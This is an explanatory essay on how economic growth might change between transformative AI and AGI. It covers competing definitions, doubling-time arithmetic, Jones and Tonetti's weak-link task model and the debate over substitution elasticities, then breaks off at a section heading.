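# From Transformative AI to AGI: What Could Happen to Economic Growth in Between

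## What "transformative AI" and "AGI" mean, and how growth is measured

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work people can do. Economists and forecasters attach growth predictions to both milestones. The two need not arrive together, although many writers treat them as a single event. AI that speeds up science could remake the economy while still being unable to cook a meal or nurse a patient. It is also possible that AI could do every job but cost so much to run that hardly anyone uses it. Output per capita (the value of the goods and services an economy produces, divided by its population) could behave quite differently between the two milestones in these two cases. Growth forecasts also depend on how the forecaster defines the milestones, and those definitions differ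 a good deal.

### Transformative AI

The term comes from grantmaking. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, wanted to discuss how much AI might matter without first settling whether machines would think like people. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered two definitions. The first is admittedly rough: AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the second, AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

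- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly what it costs to employ people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The first two descriptions on the list are about abilities, so even the founding text mixes what AI can do with its effects.

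Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that many people heard "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured something far smaller than the Industrial Revolution. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

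Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the same foundation, quantified the comparison in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, in a passage quoted by the user nostramus in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that causes another tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3 percent a year, so growth would have to reach 20 to 30 percent. At 20 percent, output doubles in about four years. Cotra's definition does not require the acceleration to happen at its historical pace, which was something like a century and a half for the first tenfold rise.

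Under Cotra's definition, the software has to be capable of causing this acceleration if people use it everywhere that using it would be profitable, but they don't have to actually use it that widely. Suppose a company finishes such a program, and hospitals, courts and building firms then take a decade to adopt it. Transformative AI exists from the first year by this definition, while measured growth may still be 2 or 3 percent. Muehlhauser similarly allowed that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen.

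Other writers define transformative AI by its observed economic impact. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses productivity growth as the sign. The argument for this definition is that a list of tasks drawn up in advance may omit important ones, whereas productivity rises only if the technology gets the work done. The argument against it is that the date then depends on how slowly buyers and regulators act, as well as on what AI can do. In the example above, the same program would count as transformative ten years later under this definition than under Cotra's.

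The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal use a different threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes it, transformative AI raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. This multiple and Cotra's tenfold apply to different quantities, so comparing them requires the growth arithmetic below.

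### Artificial general intelligence

Definitions of AGI start from what a machine can do. *AGI*, a primer from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", which matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which beats every skilled person. METR's working definition is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last months.

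These definitions leave a lot open. "Most" economically valuable work could exclude whole industries, and two of the three definitions leave out physical work altogether, so a world with AGI might still need people to lay bricks and change dressings. Growth models usually need a more precise definition. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks that humans can perform. The difference between "most" and "all" matters because, in growth models, a small share of tasks left to humans can hold back growth overall.

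Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, also says "all", and is precise about what it means for a task to be possible. Restrepo writes the amount of some kind of work that gets done, X, as

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor that goes into it, Q is the computation that goes into it, and α is the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no amount of computing power will do the job. The economy has AGI once α is finite for every kind of valuable work. Restrepo likens AGI to a recipe for turning computation into work, and a recipe is no use without ingredients. The finite number may be enormous, in which case it makes sense to leave the task to people.

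Restrepo's "every kind" includes physical work, because he assumes that computers can control whatever machines the work requires. It also includes therapy and nursing, where many people would say that only a human will do. Restrepo replies that sheer quantity can make up for the missing human touch. He argues that a system that emulates the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never tires might be too expensive to be practical, but few people would turn it down. Any remaining deficit shows up as a higher α. This is an important assumption, and readers may disagree with it if they think some patients would refuse a machine of any quality.

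Any task-based definition has the further difficulty that the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some of them over. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point this out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of their research agenda, when discussing proposals to set the bar at 80 percent of human tasks. Measured against the tasks people did in 1800, the world has probably passed that bar already. Requiring AI to do every task that people *can* do, including the ones they take up later, mostly avoids this problem but sets a much more demanding milestone.

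### Who says AGI is already here

Several prominent people said in the autumn of 2026 that AGI had arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, Fox Business). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

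Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI in a way that means it has existed for several years. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely make a coherent argument, but they were general because one could ask them about anything. Two veterans of the field disagree in the same article. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data, and Ben Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark.

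*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) applies the standard in OpenAI's charter and concludes that the public evidence does not yet show that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). For him, AGI requires the full cognitive range of the human brain plus original thought. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes the proposed test as giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers.

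None of the claims that AGI has arrived helps much in forecasting growth. Agüera y Arcas's version does not specify how many paid tasks a machine can do, and neither Brockman nor Huang claimed that machines can do all of them.

### An effect, a capability, and the order in which they arrive

"Transformative AI" refers to the effects of AI and "AGI" to its capabilities, a distinction Brynjolfsson and colleagues also made in their 2024 draft. But the terms are easy to confuse, even for the economists who made that distinction. When the same three, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, convened a conference on transformative AI in September 2025, they asked participants to assume a technology like the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* explains the phrase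 as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field. This is a description of capability, and it is close to what others call AGI.

For questions about growth, the clearest approach is to use Cotra's definition of transformative AI and the all-tasks definition of AGI. The interval is then the time from transformative AI to AGI, and it is negative if AGI comes first. Forecasters disagree about how long the interval is and even about which comes first, and the definitions alone allow any order.

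Transformative AI would come before AGI if a limited set of abilities is enough to be transformative. Karnofsky gave the example of systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while remaining worse than people at much else. He later called this idea PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". According to AISafety.info's summary of the thesis, AI able to automate research and development would be enough for explosive effects without qualifying as AGI. In the more modest "Tool World" scenario from the research organization RAND, many narrow systems make people more productive and no general intelligence appears. It is an open question whether such tools could ever produce growth of 20 percent.

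Under Restrepo's definition, AGI could come before transformative AI. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together have a peak capacity of about 10^21. If someone discovered how to do every human task with exactly as much computation as a brain uses, AGI would have arrived, but the world's computers could do the work of only 1,000 to 100,000 people. The world has more than three billion workers, so even at the higher figure, matching them would take tens of thousands of times more computing power. These estimates are crude, capacity is growing fast, and software may well do many tasks with far less computation than a brain uses. Still, if the method is discovered while computation is scarce, output will hardly change at first.

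Transformative AI and AGI would arrive together by definition if growth were the test of AGI. METR reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, used such a test in 2025, with a threshold of 10 percent growth a year. On that test, no one could announce AGI while the economy was still growing at 2 or 3 percent, and forecasters would have only one event to date. But this definition assumes that the two coincide without showing that they would. They could also coincide in fact, if the first system able to do everything were cheap and quick to deploy and no earlier system had changed growth very much.

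### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Output per capita is a country's annual output, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population, including children and retired people. Its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of total output minus that of population. Cotra's figure of 20 to 30 percent is for growth in total world output. World population grows by a little under 1 percent a year, so growth per person would be about one percentage point lower. Subtracting population growth makes a much larger proportional difference when output grows slowly.

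Growth compounds, so rates are hard to compare by eye. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.01 | World output before 1700 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.10 | World output after 1850 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 | US output per person, long-run average |
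| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 | Nadella's test for AGI |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.19 | Cotra's lower figure |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | Cotra's upper figure |

The 2 percent row is the benchmark for almost every forecast of AI and growth. US output per person has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold over 150 years. It fell well below this trend during the Great Depression and rose well above it during the Second World War, and it returned to the trend both times. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this period, but none permanently raised the long-run growth rate. The economy may have needed a steady supply of such inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. Forecasters who expect AI to raise the long-run rate are predicting something that has not happened in the United States over this period.

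A second regularity is the stability of the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. It stayed near two thirds in the United States for much of the twentieth century, though it has since drifted down. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek treat stable growth in output per person and a stable labor share as two regularities that AI might end, and they would call AI transformative if it ended either. By that definition, AI could be transformative even if growth stayed at 2 percent, as long as the labor share collapsed. Average labor income depends on both measures, so if output per person doubles while the labor share halves, average labor income does not change.

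TFP separates better methods from mere accumulation. A country can produce more because people work longer or because they have more machines, and TFP growth is whatever remains after subtracting both. A separate RAND paper on productivity calls it the "residual" and the best available proxy for technological progress. In the standard textbook model,

Y = A × K^a × N^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, N is labor, A is TFP, and a is capital's share of income, so that 1 − a is the labor share. When A rises, output rises, people invest part of the gain in new capital, and output rises again. Once capital has caught up, output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by the labor share.

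This formula puts the two numerical thresholds for transformative AI on one scale. American TFP has grown at very roughly 1 percent a year since the Second World War, so 3 to 5 times the average is 3 to 5 percent. Dividing by a labor share of two thirds gives growth in output per worker of 4.5 to 7.5 percent, which doubles output every 10 to 16 years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is still well under half of Cotra's minimum. Nadella's 10 percent falls between the two. An economy could therefore pass the milestone of Brynjolfsson and colleagues long before Cotra's, or never reach Cotra's at all. The labor share also matters for growth as well as for fairness, because if AI pushed it down to one third, the same TFP growth would eventually yield twice the growth in output.

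Finally, a rise in output can be a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time gain. If a set of AI tools made the economy 20 percent more productive and took ten years to spread, growth would rise from 2 percent to about 3.9 percent for that decade and then return to 2 percent, leaving output permanently 20 percent above its old path. A growth effect changes the growth rate itself. If AI instead permanently added one percentage point to growth, output would be lower than with the tools for about 19 years, but after 50 years it would be 63 percent above the old path. Growth rates from the first decade alone would make the tools look more important.

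A large enough level effect can temporarily meet Cotra's standard. Cotra inferred that the world economy would more than double within four years of transformative AI's arrival if the AI were fully used. A one-time doubling over four years, followed by 2 percent growth, would come very close to that without changing the long-run growth rate. Whether AI short of AGI can produce more than a one-time rise in output depends on how much the economy still needs the tasks it leaves to people.

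## Why automating only some tasks raises output by a limited amount

Economists usually study partial automation with a task model, which treats output as the combined result of many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a recent version of this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to derive a formula for how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. The increase is often surprisingly small. For example, infinitely productive software would make the United States about 2 percent richer.

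### How the task model works

The model has two parts. The first describes a single task, labeled i:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Yᵢ is the amount of the task that gets done, Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labor that firms devote to it, and mᵢ and hᵢ are the productivities of machines and people at that task. Because the two terms are added, machines can replace people completely within a task. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it at a lower cost than a worker, which can happen because the machine improves or because wages rise. If no machine can do the task, mᵢ is zero.

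The second part describes how the tasks combine into total output, Y:

Y = (Σ vᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights vᵢ add up to 1 and reflect how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When a task becomes cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, gives a historical example of each. American agriculture shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the economy as machines made farming far more productive, while the British textile industry's share of the economy grew during the Industrial Revolution as machines made textiles far cheaper.

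Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1 for the economy as a whole. Suppose that a hospital's output depends equally on diagnosis and nursing, and that σ = 0.5. The formula then becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/diagnosis + 0.5/nursing)

With one unit each of diagnosis and nursing, output is 1. Ten times as much diagnosis raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of diagnosis can raise it above 2, because patients still need nursing, which is the weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain of 20 links, where making 17 of them infinitely strong may do little to strengthen the chain.

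### The weak-link formula

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. Put the tasks that AI takes over in group A and all the others in group B, and rewrite the second equation as

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = (terms for group A) + (terms for group B)

In competitive markets, each group's fraction of the right-hand side equals its fraction of total spending. If s is the cost share of group A, then A's terms make up s of the total and B's terms make up 1 − s. Now let the output of every task in group A go to infinity. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so A's terms shrink to zero. B's terms do not change. The right-hand side is therefore 1 − s times its old value:

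Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. At σ = 0.3 the gain is less than 1 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. About two thirds of US output goes to labor, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in all of this work would raise output by 50 percent. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, it would raise output by 19 percent (they report 18). At σ = 0.75, output would be 3.4 times as high. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1, because no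 task is then essential.

These are one-time increases in the level of output. Once group A is infinitely productive, improving AI at the same tasks adds nothing, and further growth has to come from group B. The limit also applies when AI can do nearly everything. If AI became infinitely productive at 95 percent of the economy's tasks and could never do the remaining 5 percent, output would rise to 3.6 times its old level at σ = 0.3. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the last 5 percent.

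The formula holds the output of group B fixed, but displaced cognitive workers would look for other work, and some would help with the tasks that AI can't do. If they all did, doubling the labor available for those tasks while capital stayed the same, automating cognitive work would raise output by 48 percent instead of 19 percent at σ = 0.3, and would double it at σ = 0.5. This is an upper limit on the gain from moving workers, since a laid-off analyst can't immediately wire a house as well as an electrician.

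| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after perfect automation of software (before = 1) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Output after perfect automation of cognitive work | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| The same, if all displaced workers move to other tasks | 1.48 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Cost share to automate perfectly for output to double | 80% | 50% | 21% |
| Cost share to automate perfectly for output to rise tenfold | 99.5% | 90% | 54% |

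The last two rows come from turning the formula around. To multiply output by G, AI has to take over tasks with a cost share of

s = 1 − G^(−(1−σ)/σ)

### How far short of AGI a growth milestone could come

Doubling output is a useful benchmark because, under Cotra's definition, fully used transformative AI would more than double the world economy within four years. At σ = 0.75, AI could double output by perfecting tasks that account for only about a fifth of costs. Such a system could be very far from AGI, since it might do most office work but be unable to cook, build or nurse.

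At σ = 0.5, the required share is half of all costs, which is more than the share of all cognitive work. AI that did only cognitive work could still just about double output if every displaced worker successfully moved to another task. METR's working definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet that definition and double output while falling well short of AGI defined as doing every task.

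At σ = 0.3, AI has to take over 80 percent of costs to double output, and wages are only about two thirds of output. Even if machines did all paid human work infinitely well, output would rise by only 60 percent if the economy's other equipment and buildings stayed the same. Doubling output would also require more or better capital. At this value of σ, transformative AI in Cotra's sense is unlikely to come much before AGI unless it works through something the formula leaves out, such as faster research or investment.

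Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold, TFP growth of roughly 3 to 5 percent a year, is much easier to reach. If AI perfected cognitive work over ten years and σ were 0.5, the 50 percent gain would add about 4 percentage points a year to the usual 1 percent, enough to meet the threshold for a decade. At σ = 0.3, TFP growth would be just under 3 percent even if no displaced workers moved. So an economy could plausibly pass this milestone with AI that can't do any physical work.

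The formula does not show how quickly these gains would arrive. It also depends on the tasks' share of costs rather than the number of tasks, so AI might do 90 percent of the tasks on some list and have little effect on output if most of the money goes to the other 10 percent.

### How economists estimate σ

Nobody records the economy's output task by task, so economists infer σ from other data. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. They cite a review that puts this elasticity at about 0.3 on average, and more recent papers that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. When machines become cheaper, firms can do more of the tasks that machines already perform and also give machines new tasks. The elasticity between capital and labor reflects both responses, but σ reflects only the first, so σ should be lower than the measured elasticity.

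This argument gives only an upper limit on σ. If the true elasticity between capital and labor is 0.6, σ could be 0.5 or 0.3, and the table shows how different those economies would be.

Their second piece of evidence is the history of computers. Jones points out in an essay that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. They still have to decide which calculation to run. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, its share of the economy should have grown as it became cheaper. Instead, computers' share of private-business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. This is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computers, but it does not show that σ is 0.3 or that AI will follow the same pattern.

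Other work uses different values. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5 when they model the economy to 2030. They trace the figure to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Jones is also an author of the paper from the same year that uses 0.3. His essay may use a still lower value. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19 percent if this labor made up half of the economy's inputs. The weak-link formula gives that result at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

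### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to ask how much of past growth depended on automation. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of TFP growth. In the US private business sector, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital received about 35 percent of income, so this gap accounts for all of the TFP growth, and the baseline is slightly below zero.

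In this model, firms switch a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to output at first. Output rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

To measure the total effect, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms could automate no new tasks after 1950. Machines still improve at their historical pace, but firms can use them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950. As these tasks become cheaper, they take up a shrinking share of costs, just as farming did. By 2023 capital's share of income has fallen almost to zero, compared with 42 percent in reality, and further improvements in the machines add little to growth. The economy loses 87 percent of its TFP growth, and agriculture loses 28 percent. Industries in which the freeze starts in 1987 lose between 20 percent (computers) and 57 percent (motor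 vehicles), less than the economy as a whole, partly because the losses have had less time to build up.

If the estimate is roughly right, growth has depended on automating new tasks, and better machines for already automated tasks would not have been enough. AI that improved every year at writing code and answering questions, but never learned to do anything else, would contribute less and less to growth.

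The figure of 87 percent is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade, but no official statistics record this. They used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that had existed throughout the period. They then used it to estimate what fraction of each task firms had automated in one year of each decade, and took a simple average. By this measure, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

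Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and it is hard to check. A language model may have been trained on a lot of text about car factories, but there may be no reliable source on how many of them had automated windshield installation in 1957. If the true rate of automation was half the language model's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, which nearly eliminates the result. The result also depends on σ. The lost share of growth is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, and the second figure would mean that TFP fell after 1950.

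The main numbers have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated the gap to be at least 5 percentage points and warned that the numbers would change. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, Balsinde reports that automation explains "around half" of past growth. The 87 percent figure comes from the March draft, which Jones and Tonetti still describe as preliminary.

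### Is σ really below 1?

Barnett's article for Epoch AI disputes the central assumption, arguing that σ between remote and in-person work is probably well above 1, so in-person tasks would not hold the economy back very much. His main evidence is that about a third of American workers switched to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that may have been due to people leaving work altogether. Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers. Most fall between 1 and 3, and the review suggests a true value of around 4 after correcting for publication bias.

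Barnett then represents AI by multiplying the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and assumes that half of the displaced people move to in-person tasks. GDP roughly doubles at σ = 0.5. At σ = 10, which Barnett considers more realistic, it grows more than tenfold.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that the pandemic data overstate how easily remote work replaces other work. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, government stimulus supported output while they moved, and people still needed in-person work such as plumbing. The evidence on skilled and unskilled workers has a similar weakness. An employer may be able to hire a less educated person for a task that a graduate usually does, but that doesn't show that more spreadsheet work can make up for less bricklaying.

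σ may also rise over time as firms and customers find alternatives to a scarce service. For example, patients who once insisted on visiting a clinic may learn to accept a video call. Jones and Tonetti's model already includes part of this process. As firms find ways to automate more tasks, the elasticity between capital and labor rises above σ. But σ between tasks stays fixed, so the model leaves out any change in how easily one task replaces another.

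*Comment on Barnett (2025)* shows that σ can also fall. It describes an economy with two industries, accounting and bricklaying, that both need some remote and some in-person work. When remote work becomes a little cheaper, customers buy more accounting and less bricklaying, so remote and in-person work appear to be good substitutes. But as remote work becomes extremely plentiful, both industries run short of in-person work, which they cannot do without. In one version, σ starts at about 10, but output never gets much above 2.3 times its original level. Estimates based on small changes may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold increase in digital workers.

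The reply makes Barnett's σ of 10 hard to defend for very large changes, but none of this establishes that σ is 0.3. Values from 0.2 to 0.75 all seem possible on present evidence.

### Can firms work around the scarce tasks?

Firms will try to reorganize around the tasks AI can't do. Workers freed from automated tasks can concentrate on the rest. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb analyze this "focus" mechanism in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), and find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies would have strong incentives to direct their research at the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, by contrast, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey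 would also include digital workers as a separate input whose numbers can grow quickly.

Economists answer that moving workers to other tasks raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it. In the cognitive-work example with σ = 0.5, moving every displaced worker raised the gain from 50 percent to 100 percent, which is much larger but still finite. Digital workers relieve shortages only in tasks they can do, and Jones and Tonetti already treat a machine that can do a task as a full replacement for a person. Reorganization can also be slow. *Workflows and Automation* points out that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. People may therefore keep doing tasks that AI could do, so automating the first few tasks in a job has little effect and automating the last few has more.

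Coey's point about research is harder to answer. Firms have always had a reason to work on their most expensive bottlenecks, and US growth stayed near 2 percent anyway. But past experience is a weaker guide if AI makes those bottlenecks much easier to solve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with those of Davidson and colleagues, whose 2026 model allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

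In that model, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes it, the speed of automation matters as much as the existence of weak links.

### Do new products escape the list of tasks?

Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks, all of which people have always done in some form. The investment blog Bayesian Investor lists this among the assumptions behind the slow growth in their model. An economy with AI might produce things that nobody makes today, and people might spend their money on those instead of the scarce services that hold back output.

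Jones and Tonetti reply that many apparently new tasks are new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In the model, each new method makes people or machines more productive at the same task. They add that when every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output because it creates another possible weak link. They also tried a version in which inventors create new kinds of goods and report that it gave many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to future work.

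The reply works better for farming than for products with no obvious predecessor. If AI made personalized entertainment or advice so attractive that people chose it over restaurant meals and travel, spending would shift toward the abundant tasks. This would amount to a higher σ and raise the limit on output. But people would still need food, housing and care, so new products would have to change how these are provided to remove the limit altogether.

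Bayesian Investor's larger disagreement is about timing. The blog's author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, after which the weak links would mostly be things like energy instead of human labor. The author argues that σ between human and automated tasks would then no longer matter much. This is compatible with the weak-link formula, and the author expects that Jones's model would produce similarly fast growth with the same assumptions about robots.

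## How fast output could grow while automation is partial

The weak-link formula gives how much output can rise when machines take over some tasks, but the growth rate also depends on how long the rise takes. Suppose partial automation eventually makes the economy a third richer. If this takes 30 years, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth. If it takes five years, it adds almost six. According to Conversable Economist, changes of this kind will probably take "a few decades", with only modest effects on total growth for the next ten or twenty years. Korinek and colleagues work out what would have to be true for a rise of that size to happen by 2030.

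### AI's abilities and the US economy up to late 2026

METR measures AI's abilities by time horizon. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about one hour, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

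METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for one model as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

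An AI model with a long time horizon may still be unable to do a day's work in an ordinary job. Models do best on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons based on METR's benchmark with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

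The US economy has also grown quickly recently. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is growth of about 1.1 percent in three months, which would come to 4.3 percent if it continued for a year. Quarterly rates vary a lot. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows a rate of 2.2 percent in the previous quarter and a range of about 0 to 4 percent during 2025. BEA's first estimate for the third quarter was only 3.4 percent, and the next one is due on December 23, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026).

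Some of this growth comes from building data centers rather than from using AI. Construction counts as investment, so it raises GDP even while the building stands empty. BEA attributes the acceleration mainly to investment and government spending, and Brown links the upward revision partly to the AI build-out. But BEA subtracts imports, so a server made abroad adds nothing to GDP when an American company buys it. Construction also adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If spending on data centers rose from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in one year, it would add about one percentage point to that year's growth, but almost nothing in later years if it stayed at 3 percent.

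Using AI should eventually raise total factor productivity (TFP), because firms would get more done with the same workers and equipment. But US TFP had not risen sharply by September 2026, according to 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*.

The effect is small partly because most firms still use little AI. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used it, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms tended to be larger, so they employed 32 percent of workers. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. These figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for a single task.

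Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the 2030 scenarios, expects productivity to follow a "J-curve," in which companies first pay to reorganize their data and give models the background they need, and benefit only later. 赵 also reports McCrory's estimate that current models, used as people use them now, could raise labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year as the gains spread over the next decade. After ten years, output per worker would be about 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

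The need to check AI's work may also slow AI's adoption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) points out that the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. A project that takes AI a day may take a person many hours to check, so a longer time horizon doesn't automatically lead to more use.

### The inputs to the 2030 scenarios

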